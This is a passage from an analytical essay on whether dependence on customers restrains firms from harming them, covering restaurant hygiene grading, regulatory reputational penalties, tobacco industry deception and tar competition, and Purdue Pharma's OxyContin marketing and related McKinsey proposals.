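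Later evidence from New York City is more encouraging. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports a study by Firestone and Hedberg. It found that salmonella infections fell by 5.3 per cent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began, compared with the five years before. The study compares only one city with the rest of its state, so something else may have caused the fall. The evidence that customers reward clean restaurants is much stronger than the evidence that fewer people fall ill as a result.

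### Customers and third parties

If firms fear losing business, they should suffer more for harming the people they trade with than for harming anyone else. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) tested this on financial and other firms that British regulators had penalised. Britain suited an event study unusually well because the regulators announced nothing until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and the size of the fine at the same time.

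On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. But this loss came from cases in which firms had harmed customers or investors, and Armour and colleagues found no such loss when the victims were third parties. In a summary for VoxEU, they concluded that regulators should fine firms much more heavily for wrongs against third parties, since the market does not penalize those wrongs.

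Pollution is a common way for firms to harm third parties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of their violations came out, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, which left little to attribute to reputation. They studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but knew the fines in only 148 cases, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent data, share prices fell by less, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant.

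These studies are some of the best evidence that depending on customers restrains firms, since the extra punishment disappears when the victims have no business to take elsewhere. They also suggest that people could lose this protection if AI firms traded mainly with each other and people became third parties to that trade.

The ninefold figure is limited evidence that customers punish firms, though, because Armour and colleagues group customers with investors, and cheated investors can sell their shares or demand a higher return even if no customer leaves. Financial firms also depend unusually heavily on trust. New clients have reason to doubt what they are buying from a bank that has cheated others, whereas a factory that has polluted a river can still make good paint.

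### When customers want the harm

Needing customers can also make a firm more harmful to third parties, if customers are paying for the harm. Many American drivers must have their car's exhaust tested at a private garage. The driver wants the car to pass, while the people who breathe the fumes would prefer an honest test.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Drivers can easily use what Hirschman called exit to punish a garage, but here they used it to punish honest testing. Competition therefore led garages to please their customers in ways that harmed everybody else.

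### What the successes have in common

Customers' departures hurt firms most when people learned about the harm before they chose what to buy, knew which product to blame, and could easily buy something else. All three conditions hold when restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows, because customers see a particular restaurant's grade before they sit down and can usually find another restaurant nearby. Posted grades also come close to meeting the condition in Klein and Leffler's model that buyers find out about poor quality by their next purchase.

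When one of the conditions was missing, the punishment was weaker or hit the wrong firm. Parents who could not tell which toymakers were careless also bought fewer toys from careful ones. Los Angeles diners before 1998 could already eat elsewhere, and many returned to the same restaurants often enough to make a good reputation valuable. But a dirtier kitchen did not reduce a restaurant's revenue, because customers could not see it.

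Reputation had some effect even without the grades. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that restaurants had more reason to keep clean if they belonged to a chain or had more repeat customers, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. Posting the grades still improved hygiene significantly. Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information, which customers in Los Angeles got from a public inspector.

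## Cigarettes and harm that arrives decades after the sale

A diner who sees a bad hygiene grade in a restaurant window can eat next door the same evening. But a cigarette smoked at 20 can contribute to a lung cancer that appears at 60, and nicotine makes quitting hard even for smokers who know this. Cigarettes therefore blocked the first two of the five steps between harming customers and losing money.

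The delay hid the danger from scientists as well as from smokers. The economist John Calfee writes in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986) that cigarettes were already a mature mass market in the United States in the 1920s. Yet *Consumer Reports* noted in 1938 that unbiased scientists had mostly failed to work out how harmful smoking was. Two well-designed studies finally revealed a strong correlation with lung cancer in 1950. A historian of tobacco told the Associated Press that nearly half of American adults smoked by the 1950s (*The rise and fall of America's deadly love affair with the cigarette*, ABC News, 2026). The companies had sold cigarettes to a mass market for about thirty years before their customers had good evidence of the danger.

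### The scare of 1953 and the Frank Statement

When the evidence did reach smokers, some reacted quickly. Newspapers and magazines covered the cancer studies heavily, along with an experiment in which cigarette tar, the sticky residue of the smoke, caused skin cancer in mice. Cigarette sales per person had risen almost without interruption since 1931, but Calfee reports that they fell by 3 per cent in 1953 and another 6 per cent in 1954.

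In December 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and brought in a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement, in more than 400 newspapers. The companies told smokers that scientists disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and said they believed their own products were "not injurious to health". They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research through a new industry committee. Liggett & Myers was the only large company that did not sign.

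Some of the companies' own staff already took the danger seriously. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research in February 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. But a manager could still honestly have doubted the link in January 1954. That year, even the American Cancer Society said only that the evidence justified a suspicion.

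Honest doubt became much harder afterwards. Three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they asked believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. The companies publicly denied for decades that smoking caused lung cancer and that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

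This is strong evidence that needing customers doesn't keep a firm from deceiving them. The companies published the Frank Statement because they feared losing smokers, so their need for customers motivated the deception. Reassuring smokers was easier than making a safe cigarette, which nobody knew how to do, and smokers couldn't check the reassurance themselves.

### Competing on filters and tar

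Fear of losing customers also led the companies to compete to sell cigarettes that seemed less dangerous, even while they jointly denied the danger. No law required them to compete this way. This is the best case in the history of tobacco for thinking that needing customers restrains firms. Calfee, a former economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator that polices advertising, made that case in detail.

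Lorillard, a small company with 6 per cent of the market, launched Kent in 1952 with a filter that greatly reduced tar and nicotine. Liggett & Myers brought out a filter brand in 1953, and the other four large companies followed in 1954. Filter brands grew from 1 or 2 per cent of sales in 1950 to more than 10 per cent by the end of 1954 and 35 per cent in 1957.

The smaller companies advertised by frightening people about other brands. Kent's television commercials showed the dark stain that smoke left on its filter, and Philip Morris promised to take "the fear out of smoking". The trade press complained that these advertisements reminded everyone that cigarettes might be harmful. All four smaller companies used them anyway, while the two largest companies, American Tobacco and R. J. Reynolds, never did.

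A frightening advertisement can raise a small cigarette company's sales but lower a large one's. Suppose the advertisement reduces all cigarette sales by 6 per cent, but brings the advertiser new sales equal to 1.5 per cent of the original market. A company that began with 6 per cent of the market ends up with sales equal to about 7.1 per cent of the original market, a gain of nearly a fifth. A company that began with 30 per cent ends up with 29.7 per cent, a loss of 1 per cent. Heidhues and colleagues' model of deceptive products makes the same prediction, because a firm with a small market share earns less when every firm stays silent.

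Calfee argues that the FTC then stopped this competition twice. Guidelines it drafted in 1954 and issued in 1955 barred advertisers from mentioning throats, lungs or any physical effect of smoking, and from making claims about tar without scientific proof. Advertisers went back to taste and pleasure, and sales recovered strongly in 1955.

In 1957 *Reader's Digest* and *Consumer Reports* published new tests of filter cigarettes, and the companies began to compete again by advertising their tar levels, citing the magazines' measurements as proof. The contest became known as the "Tar Derby". Average tar and nicotine, weighted by sales, had barely changed in three decades, but fell by nearly 40 per cent between mid-1957 and the end of 1959.

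In December 1959 the FTC told the companies that it would treat any claim about tar as a claim about health, and would demand evidence from studies of disease. Because lung cancer takes so long to develop, nobody could have produced that evidence for many years. The companies agreed to stop making claims about tar, and tar levels almost stopped falling. *Reader's Digest* found practically no change between 1961 and 1963, and blamed the FTC. The FTC reversed its policy in 1966.

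Calfee is persuasive about the regulator's mistakes. In 1950 the FTC ruled that moderate smoking was "not appreciably harmful" to healthy people who were used to it, and decided that reducing tar much was technically impossible. The companies disproved the second claim within a decade because they feared losing worried smokers to one another. He is less persuasive about why sales recovered in 1955. The end of frightening advertisements may have helped, but smokers had also just read the Frank Statement and may have found the new filters reassuring.

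His own account also shows that competition was weak when nobody measured its results. The 1957 tests showed that companies had altered their filters so much to improve the flavour that filter cigarettes generally gave smokers as much tar as plain ones. A Kent tested in 1955 yielded six times as much tar as one tested in 1952. But Lorillard made the earlier Kent filter with crocidolite, a form of asbestos that causes cancer. Because smokers could see filters but not what reached their lungs, companies competed to offer filters and competed to reduce tar only when magazines published the figures.

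### What smokers did with low-tar cigarettes

Calfee's argument depends on the claim that lower-tar cigarettes saved lives, and he cites later studies in which lung cancer deaths fell roughly in proportion to tar. Most of the evidence since he wrote contradicts that claim.

Laboratories measured tar with a machine that took one same-sized, two-second puff a minute. Manufacturers could lower the result by putting tiny holes in the filter, so that the machine drew in air along with the smoke. But people smoke to get nicotine, and if a cigarette supplies less of it, they can compensate, as researchers call it, by puffing harder, inhaling more deeply, smoking more cigarettes or covering the holes with their fingers.

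Suppose an ordinary cigarette yields 20 milligrams of tar and 1.2 of nicotine in the machine test, and a "light" one yields half as much of each. A smoker who wants 24 milligrams of nicotine a day takes in 400 milligrams of tar from either brand. Only a cigarette with less tar for the same amount of nicotine would help this smoker, and diluting the smoke with air does not change the ratio of tar to nicotine.

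Real smokers compensate for a cigarette's lower yield, though not always completely. In 1983 Neal Benowitz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that smokers of low-yield cigarettes had about as much nicotine in their bodies as other smokers. Philip Morris had good reason to expect this, because in its own 1975 tests people took larger puffs from Marlboro Lights than from ordinary Marlboros and got no less smoke.

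Jeffrey Harris and colleagues followed more than 900,000 Americans through the 1980s and published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004. People who smoked low-tar or very low-tar brands were as likely to die of lung cancer as people who smoked medium-tar filter cigarettes. Only smokers of high-tar unfiltered cigarettes had a higher risk. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute had already reviewed fifty years of changes in cigarette design and found no evidence that they had benefited public health. In 2014 the US Surgeon General concluded that design changes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer.

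Harris's results are consistent with a weaker version of Calfee's case. Most cigarettes of the mid-1950s were at least as strong as the unfiltered brands that did worst in the study, so the Tar Derby may have saved some lives by driving them off the market. The later shift to "light" brands probably saved very few. It may even have caused deaths, if worried smokers switched to light brands instead of quitting. The companies benefited from such switching because it kept those smokers as customers, who were worth as much to them as any others.

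### Leaving, and who takes the place of those who leave

By the late 1960s, Americans had a Surgeon General's report on smoking and a warning on every pack, so the delay in noticing the harm was less of an obstacle, at least for adults. Addiction was still an obstacle. In a 2022 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about two thirds of adult smokers wanted to quit, about half had tried in the past year, and fewer than one in ten had succeeded.

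Investors have long understood the commercial value of addiction. Medical Xpress (2011) quotes Warren Buffett on why he liked the cigarette business: "It costs a penny to make. Sell it for a dollar. It's addictive." The article also quotes the Stanford historian Robert Proctor, who says the industry's scientists designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible, until they took almost no effort to sell.

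But a company whose customers quit slowly and die early still needs new ones. In February 1984 Diane Burrows, a market researcher at R. J. Reynolds, wrote in a secret report that younger adults were "the only source of replacement smokers". She compared an industry that failed to attract them to a population that has no children. OxyRomandie's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking* lists, under 1982, a company paper that contains the same phrase and the finding that fewer than 31 per cent of smokers started after the age of 18 and only 5 per cent after 24.

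Court papers made Burrows's report public. *Target Youth, Said Tobacco Firm's Memo*, Amy Kuebelbeck's story for the Associated Press, reported that researchers at R. J. Reynolds knew from federal studies that people started smoking as early as 12. The researchers recommended committing staff and money to younger adult smokers for the long term. R. J. Reynolds used the word "adult" throughout, but if more than two thirds of smokers had started by 18, as its own figures indicated, a company that wanted to be somebody's first brand would find most of its prospects among children.

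A smoker's first brand mattered because smokers seldom switched. The *Mangini report*, which lawyers compiled from company documents after suing R. J. Reynolds over its Joe Camel cartoon advertisements, describes how smokers typically stayed with their first brand for many years as their daily consumption grew. The lawyers were trying to win a case, but Philip Morris's marketers held a similar view. They called the ability to attract new smokers and turn them into a "young adult franchise" the key to developing a brand, in a document from about 1992 reproduced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Company Quotes on Marketing to Kids* (2026).

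Brand loyalty also weakened the competition that Calfee admired. If established smokers rarely switch, a company gains little by offering them a safer cigarette and much more by appealing to teenagers, who won't fall ill for decades.

### The profit on each death

In 2013 Proctor estimated that cigarette companies earn about one cent of profit per cigarette and that one person dies for every million cigarettes smoked, Nautilus reports. At that rate, companies make about $10,000 for each customer their cigarettes kill. Proctor reasoned that companies will not give up this $10,000 to save a customer's life, so a life is worth roughly that much to them. The US Food and Drug Administration valued a life at $7.9 million when it proposed new cigarette warnings in 2010.

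The Tobacco Atlas, a reference work by two health charities, gives a lower figure of about $7,000 in profit per death. This is the industry's worldwide profit in 2013, more than $44 billion, divided by 6.3 million deaths, according to Reuters' *Industry makes $7,000 for each tobacco death, health campaigners claim* (2015). People smoked about 5.8 trillion cigarettes that year, so the industry made about 0.76 cents per cigarette, and there was one death for every 920,000 cigarettes. That death rate is close to Proctor's, so the two estimates differ mainly on profit.

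People who die this year were mostly harmed by cigarettes from earlier decades, which weakens both calculations. Another way to check the death rate is to count the cigarettes in a lifetime of smoking. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 50 years smokes 365,000. Tobacco kills up to half of its users, according to the University of Bath's *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025). If it kills half of these lifelong smokers, there is one death for every 730,000 cigarettes, which is reasonably close to one per million.

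A figure of one cent of profit per cigarette is far too low for an American company today. Altria owns Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro for the US market. According to Altria (2017), it made an adjusted operating profit of $7.6 billion on 127 billion cigarettes and cigars in 2015, or about 6 cents each. Its accounts in edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting* show a profit of more than $10 billion on these products in 2025. It sold roughly half as many that year, so it made about 16 cents on each.

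| Calculation | Profit per cigarette | Cigarettes per death | Profit per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proctor, 2013 | 1 cent | 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Tobacco Atlas, for 2013 | 0.76 cents | 920,000 | $7,000 |
| Altria, 2015 | 6 cents | 1,000,000 | $60,000 |
| Altria, 2025 | about 16 cents | 1,000,000 | about $160,000 |

A company that refuses to give up $160,000 to prevent a death shows only that it values the life at less than $160,000, so Altria's larger figure does not mean that it values its customers' lives sixteen times as highly as Proctor's companies did. A larger profit per death gives a company a stronger reason to go on selling.

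Altria does lose money when a customer dies. A pack-a-day smoker who dies ten years early would have bought another 73,000 cigarettes, which at a profit of 16 cents each are worth about $11,700 to the company, before discounting for the decades it would wait for that money. Altria could therefore profitably spend up to about $11,700 per death prevented on a safer cigarette that sold equally well. But it would lose about $160,000 for each death it prevented by selling fewer cigarettes, so its financial incentive to keep customers alive is less than a tenth as strong as its incentive to sell to them.

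### Fewer smokers, higher profits

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4 per cent in 1965 to 9.1 per cent in 2025, according to Richardson (2026), president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. She attributes the decline to taxes, smoke-free laws, public education and help with quitting. If losing customers disciplined cigarette companies, this decline should have hurt them badly.

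*The Economist* reported in October 2025 that the United States had lost about 20 million smokers in a decade, while the industry's operating margins had risen from about 50 to about 60 per cent. Official surveys suggest a smaller decline. They put the number of adult smokers at about 40 million in 2014, and iHeart's *American Cigarette Smoking Rate Drops To Historic Low* (2026) reports 25.2 million for 2024. Altria's accounts, however, confirm the rise in margins. Operating profit in its smoking business was 46.4 per cent of revenue after excise taxes in 2015, and 64.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Altria Group Inc Earnings* (2026).

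Companies can do this because smokers respond only weakly to price. Nautilus cites a Surgeon General's estimate that smoking falls by 4 per cent when cigarette prices rise by 10 per cent. Altria made $1.19 a pack in 2015. If a manufacturer making that much on a $6 pack raised the price by 60 cents and kept the whole increase, it would make $1.79 a pack and sell 4 per cent fewer packs, so its profit would rise by about 44 per cent.

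Raising prices works only if rival manufacturers raise theirs too. That is easier in a market with few sellers, and Altria had about half of US retail cigarette sales in 2016. The remaining smokers are probably also the most heavily addicted and the least likely to quit over another price rise. In the third quarter of 2026, Altria sold 2.9 per cent fewer cigarettes than a year earlier but raised its prices by 4.4 per cent.

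Altria would presumably be even richer if none of its customers had left, and raising prices has not entirely protected its sales. Its revenue from smoking products, including excise taxes, fell from $21.8 billion in 2023 to $20.5 billion in 2025. But managers whose profits grow every year have little reason to feel punished by their customers. No single company could have prevented most of the losses by treating smokers better, because people were giving up cigarettes rather than switching brands.

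### Nicotine without smoke

Cigarette companies now also sell e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches and devices that heat tobacco without burning it. Burning produces most of the toxic substances in cigarette smoke, so a smoker who switches completely to one of these products probably avoids much of the harm. If companies developed them because health-conscious smokers would otherwise have stopped buying from them, needing customers did eventually restrain the industry.

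Some of the history fits this explanation. In 1988, long before e-cigarettes were serious competition, R. J. Reynolds test-marketed Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. The company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the project. Smokers disliked the taste, and the company withdrew Premier within a year. So at least one company tried to sell a product it thought was safer, and failed partly because its customers preferred ordinary cigarettes.

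Philip Morris International, which split from Altria in 2008 and sells Marlboro outside the United States, has changed the most since then. PMI (2025) reported that smoke-free products brought in 41 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and that this revenue had grown 17.7 per cent in a year. These products also provided more than 42 per cent of gross profit, so the company earned slightly more gross profit on each dollar of smoke-free sales than on each dollar of cigarette sales. It was giving up no profit by switching its customers to them. The change still has value, since restraint does not require a firm to act against its own interests, but it gives little evidence of what the company would do if the safer product were less profitable.

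It also matters whether the people buying the new products are smokers switching from cigarettes or people who would never have smoked. UC Davis' *CDC's MMWR on Tobacco Product Use Among Adults* reports that the number of American adults who only smoked cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million between 2017 and 2023, while the number who only used e-cigarettes grew by about 7.2 million, so overall tobacco use did not change. If most of the new e-cigarette users had switched from cigarettes, their health has probably benefited a good deal. If many were young people who would never have smoked, the cigarette companies have found replacement customers again, though they did not sell all of these e-cigarettes. The totals do not show which happened, because they do not follow individuals from one product to another.

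*Big Tobacco's Script for 2026*, from the campaigners at Expose Tobacco, accepts that the newer products may expose people to fewer harmful chemicals, but argues that companies sell them to keep people hooked, since their profits would vanish if everyone gave up nicotine. This is very likely the companies' motive, and we would expect it of firms that depend on their customers.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the companies have kept selling cigarettes wherever they remain profitable. Even at Philip Morris International, cigarettes supplied most of the growth in a record quarter, according to Insider Monkey's *Philip Morris (PM) Passed 40% Smoke-Free Revenue, but Cigarettes Did the Growing*. Altria promoted its MarkTen e-cigarette as an innovation in 2016, when the shops that stocked it accounted for about 55 per cent of retail e-cigarette volume. In 2025 Altria's e-cigarette revenue was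 minus $13 million, and smoking products still brought in 88 per cent of its total revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Altria earned a higher margin on oral products such as pouches than on cigarettes, yet it sold 4.3 per cent fewer oral products than a year before.

Meddings and Rutherford (2025) report in *Japan Tobacco Is Doubling Down on Cheap Cigarettes* that Japan Tobacco has instead concentrated on traditional cigarettes and bought the American maker of Eagle 20's, a discount brand popular with smokers who are short of money. The company expects discount cigarettes to make up more than 40 per cent of the US market by 2027. Japan Tobacco needs its customers as much as Philip Morris International does, and it has responded by selling them cheaper cigarettes.

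## Prescription opioids, chosen by doctors and paid for by insurers

For most patients who took OxyContin, a doctor chose the drug and an insurer paid most of the price, whereas smokers choose and pay for their own cigarettes. If the drug harmed these patients, they had little money of their own to spend elsewhere, so the third of the five steps from harm to lost revenue failed.

Revenue from OxyContin rose from $48 million in 1996 to $3.1 billion in 2010, as Alpert, Evans and colleagues report in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2021). Between 1999 and 2020, opioid overdoses killed 564,000 Americans, and prescription opioids accounted for 263,000 of those deaths, according to *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices from 1997 to 2020*. Many companies made these opioids, and many of the people who died had no prescription for them.

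### From the sales visit to the patient

A sale often began when a sales representative visited a doctor. After the launch, Purdue increased its representatives from 318 to 671 and its list of doctors to visit from 33,000 to 94,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. Representatives earned $55,000 a year on average, plus bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000.

The most detailed account of the visits comes from a lawsuit by the Massachusetts Attorney General, and many of its allegations quote Purdue's own records. The suit alleges that Purdue's representatives visited doctors and pharmacists in the state more than 150,000 times after May 2007, at over $200 a visit. It also alleges that the representatives asked doctors which patients they were about to see and pressed them to commit to putting those patients on Purdue's drugs. Purdue replied that the state had taken "snippets" out of context and that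 the complaint was full of inaccurate allegations (CNN, *Purdue Pharma sought secret plan to become 'end-to-end pain provider,' lawsuit alleges*, 2019).

Doctors could have prescribed something else, but they often knew less about OxyContin than Purdue did. The drug's original label, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, included a statement that its slow release was believed to make abuse less likely. But crushing the tablet released twelve hours' worth of oxycodone at once. Although oxycodone is stronger than morphine, Purdue's staff told Richard Sackler, whose family owned the company, in 1997 that doctors thought it was weaker and were therefore using OxyContin much earlier for pain not caused by cancer.

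Some doctors knew they were doing harm. One ran pain clinics in Massachusetts and Rhode Island where patients queued out of the door and waited up to five hours. According to the Attorney General, a Purdue representative warned the company in January 2012 that federal drug agents were investigating him, and soon reported that insurers had cut him off and he was charging patients $300 in cash. Purdue did not tell its staff to stop promoting opioids to him until July 2013. He had prescribed more than 367,000 of its pills since 2008, which brought Purdue nearly $2 million. Seventeen of the patients he prescribed them to died of opioid overdoses.

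Purdue kept a list of doctors it suspected of improper prescribing. In 2012 an employee asked the head of sales to tell health insurers who was on it, and Purdue refused, according to the allegations in RACmonitor's *Opioid Lawsuit Targets Purdue Family and President as Defendants*.

Insurers had the most power to refuse, and a financial reason to, since they paid for treating addiction and overdoses. In December 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey prepared a presentation for Purdue that became public in a 2020 court filing. It shows who paid what for a typical $530 prescription in a CVS plan under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. In the first phase of coverage, the patient paid $46 and the plan paid about $185, after Purdue gave back about $300 in rebates and fees. A patient who gave up the drug therefore saved $46, while Purdue lost about $230 in revenue.

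If CVS had moved OxyContin to a less favoured category, the average patient would have paid $260. McKinsey estimated that if CVS had stopped covering the drug, OxyContin's share of the plan's market for long-acting opioids would have fallen from 22 to 10 per cent in 2018. But Purdue's net sales would have risen from $67 million to $84 million, because it would no longer have paid rebates. On these figures, CVS could have protected many patients by refusing to pay for OxyContin, but this would not have punished Purdue.

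Even when an insurer refused, patients could switch to another. Blue Cross Blue Shield dropped a doctor in Stoneham, Massachusetts, for writing too many opioid prescriptions. A Purdue representative recorded that three quarters of the affected patients switched insurers to stay with the doctor. In Hirschman's terms, they used exit against the company that was trying to limit their supply.

Pharmacists could refuse to fill a prescription, and they could see which doctors wrote suspicious ones. In 2013 a Purdue representative reported that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid would not fill any prescriptions from a doctor in Ludlow, Massachusetts. Two years earlier, an insurer had been denying his OxyContin prescriptions. Purdue stopped promoting opioids to him in November 2013, and his prescriptions of its drugs fell by 99 per cent within six months. Growing scrutiny of the doctor may explain part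 of the drop.

Patients had little information except their doctor's advice and leaflets. One Purdue guide told people in pain that opioids, taken as directed, "give relief – not a 'high'". Stopping opioids after more than a few days' use can cause severe withdrawal, so many patients learned how hard it was to quit only when they tried. In McKinsey's data for 2017, 44 per cent of OxyContin patients had prescriptions lasting more than six months.

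### States where doctors hesitated

Purdue did lose sales where doctors were reluctant to prescribe. Alpert and colleagues used this to estimate how many deaths OxyContin caused.

When Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines on triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In 2001 only 57.6 per cent of California's doctors asked for the forms, so the rest could not prescribe such drugs.

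Purdue's market research before the launch found that doctors in triplicate states would rarely prescribe OxyContin. The researchers recommended promoting it only in other states, because the few extra prescriptions from triplicate states probably wouldn't justify a separate marketing effort. Purdue's 1999 budget also included $750,000 for a programme to influence how triplicate states regulated opioids.

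By 2000, the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as triplicate states. Alpert and colleagues used this difference as a natural experiment. They measured how much overdose death rates rose in the other states after 1996 and subtracted the rise in triplicate states. They assumed that without OxyContin, death rates would have followed similar trends in both groups, as they had before 1996. Triplicate states began with the higher death rate, but the other states overtook them within a few years.

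| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without triplicate forms | Increase over the rate expected without the extra exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

These states averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year from 1996 to 2017. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 4.21 lower, or 34 per cent, if the states had used triplicate forms when OxyContin arrived. They estimate that deaths involving opioids would have been 45 per cent lower.

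Alpert and colleagues tested whether something else about the triplicate states might explain the difference. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that mostly did not need the forms, was equally common in both groups of states. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern as overdoses. No combination of five other states had such low growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

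Indiana and Michigan provide the best evidence that marketing mattered. Both abolished triplicate forms in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths then rose much as deaths did in states that had never used the forms. The five triplicate states had all abolished theirs by 2004, yet their deaths stayed comparatively low. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the lasting difference came from marketing, because Purdue kept sending its representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most. But they have no state-level figures for Purdue's early marketing, so they rely on its launch documents and on payments to doctors in 2013–2016, which were 44 to 71 per cent higher per person in the states without triplicate forms.

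*Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality* (Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues, 2019) covers such payments, including meals, from all opioid companies. It compares what doctors in each US county received between 2013 and 2015 with overdose deaths from prescription opioids a year later. Deaths were 18 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in the number of payments per person, but only 9 per cent higher for the same increase in their dollar value. Many small gifts may therefore matter more than a few large ones. But companies aim their marketing at doctors who already prescribe heavily, so some counties with more payments would probably have had more deaths anyway. The triplicate comparison is better evidence of cause, because most of the states had adopted the forms long before OxyContin existed.

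The triplicate states also show that a firm can depend on its customers' decisions without those customers restraining it to protect the people it harms. Doctors' reluctance to prescribe reduced Purdue's sales, but that reluctance came largely from paperwork and fear of the state.

### Paying insurers for overdoses

By 2017 major insurers were considering limits on OxyContin, and McKinsey advised Purdue on how to keep them paying for it, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *McKinsey Documents* (2023).

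McKinsey proposed that Purdue pay a rebate for each customer who overdosed or became addicted. The rebate would be due after a person's first diagnosis of either, if they had received OxyContin within the previous month. The presentation lists the recipients as insurers and the benefit managers who negotiate drug prices for them, though some news reports said the rebates would go to pharmacies or distributors. CVS, which is on the list, is both a benefit manager and a pharmacy chain.

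McKinsey suggested a price per case of either $6,360, the cost of a year's supply of OxyContin, or $14,810, an estimate of the extra medical costs in the year around the diagnosis. It expected 2,484 cases among CVS's members in 2019, which would have cost Purdue $15.8 million at the lower price or $36.8 million at the higher one. It expected 8,306 cases across seven large insurers and benefit managers, at a cost of up to $123 million.

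A large enough payment for each overdose would have given Purdue a reason to prevent overdoses, just as a carmaker that pays for every breakdown has a reason to build more reliable cars. But McKinsey based its prices on the cost of the drug or of medical care, and included nothing for the harm of addiction or death to the patient. At the higher price, Purdue would have covered the insurer's expected medical costs, removing much of the insurer's financial reason to drop the drug. Keeping OxyContin on insurers' lists of covered drugs was one of the three aims McKinsey gave for such a contract, along with giving insurers and Purdue a shared interest in addressing the opioid crisis and publicly demonstrating Purdue's commitment.

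CVS and the insurer Anthem said they never received such rebates, according to The Hill's *Top consulting firm McKinsey suggested Purdue Pharma give pharmacies rebates*. The presentation is therefore evidence of how Purdue's advisers priced the harm, not of what Purdue paid. The same court filing contains an email that a McKinsey consultant sent to a colleague in July 2018, after states had sued one of Purdue's directors. The consultant, who was worried about legal action rather than losing customers, asked whether they should do anything besides "eliminating all our documents and emails" in case McKinsey became the next target.

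### Project Tango

Purdue also considered selling treatment to people who had become addicted to opioids. In September 2014 Kathe Sackler, a board member, joined a call about Project Tango, a secret plan for Purdue to become "an end-to-end pain provider" by selling both painkillers and Suboxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. The Massachusetts Attorney General's complaint reproduces some of the slides about the plan. Staff called addiction treatment an attractive market and noted that 40 to 60 per cent of patients who finished a course of Suboxone would relapse and need it again. They presented the plan to the board in February 2015, and Purdue dropped it in March.

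Selling Suboxone can save lives, but a company that also sells the painkiller loses less by causing addiction. If a patient becomes addicted and gives up OxyContin, the company loses the future revenue from that patient's prescriptions, but it gets some of the money back by selling the treatment. Purdue never acted on Project Tango, so the plan shows only that its staff had considered this source of revenue.

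The documents are stronger evidence of deception. Purdue had told doctors and patients in its publications that addiction was rare among people who took opioids properly. According to the Attorney General, the Project Tango team wrote privately that opioids and addiction were "naturally linked" and that anyone with a prescription could become addicted.

### A pill that was harder to crush

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush, snort or inject. Prescriptions fell afterwards, so the change probably reduced its sales to people who had been misusing the drug. This is the best evidence that Purdue restrained itself, but Purdue made the change about ten years after reports of widespread abuse and three years after pleading guilty to misleading marketing.

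Purdue also had a commercial reason to change the pill, because its patents on the original were due to expire in April 2013. Competitors had briefly sold generic copies in 2004 and 2005, and sales of the brand fell until Purdue forced the generics off the market for infringing its patents. *Protocol*, a plan for a study of the new pill's effects, records that in April 2013 the FDA let Purdue state on the label that the pill was expected to reduce abuse by snorting and injecting. The FDA also refused to approve generic copies of the original. The new pill therefore protected Purdue from cheaper competition as well as making abuse harder.

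Purdue then promoted laws that favoured the new version. In 2014 it reported that it had helped pass a Massachusetts law that stopped pharmacists dispensing an easily crushed opioid if a harder-to-crush one was available. These facts make the change weak evidence that fear of losing customers restrained Purdue. They don't prove that Purdue changed the pill only for money, since developing a drug takes years and it launched the new version well before the patents expired.

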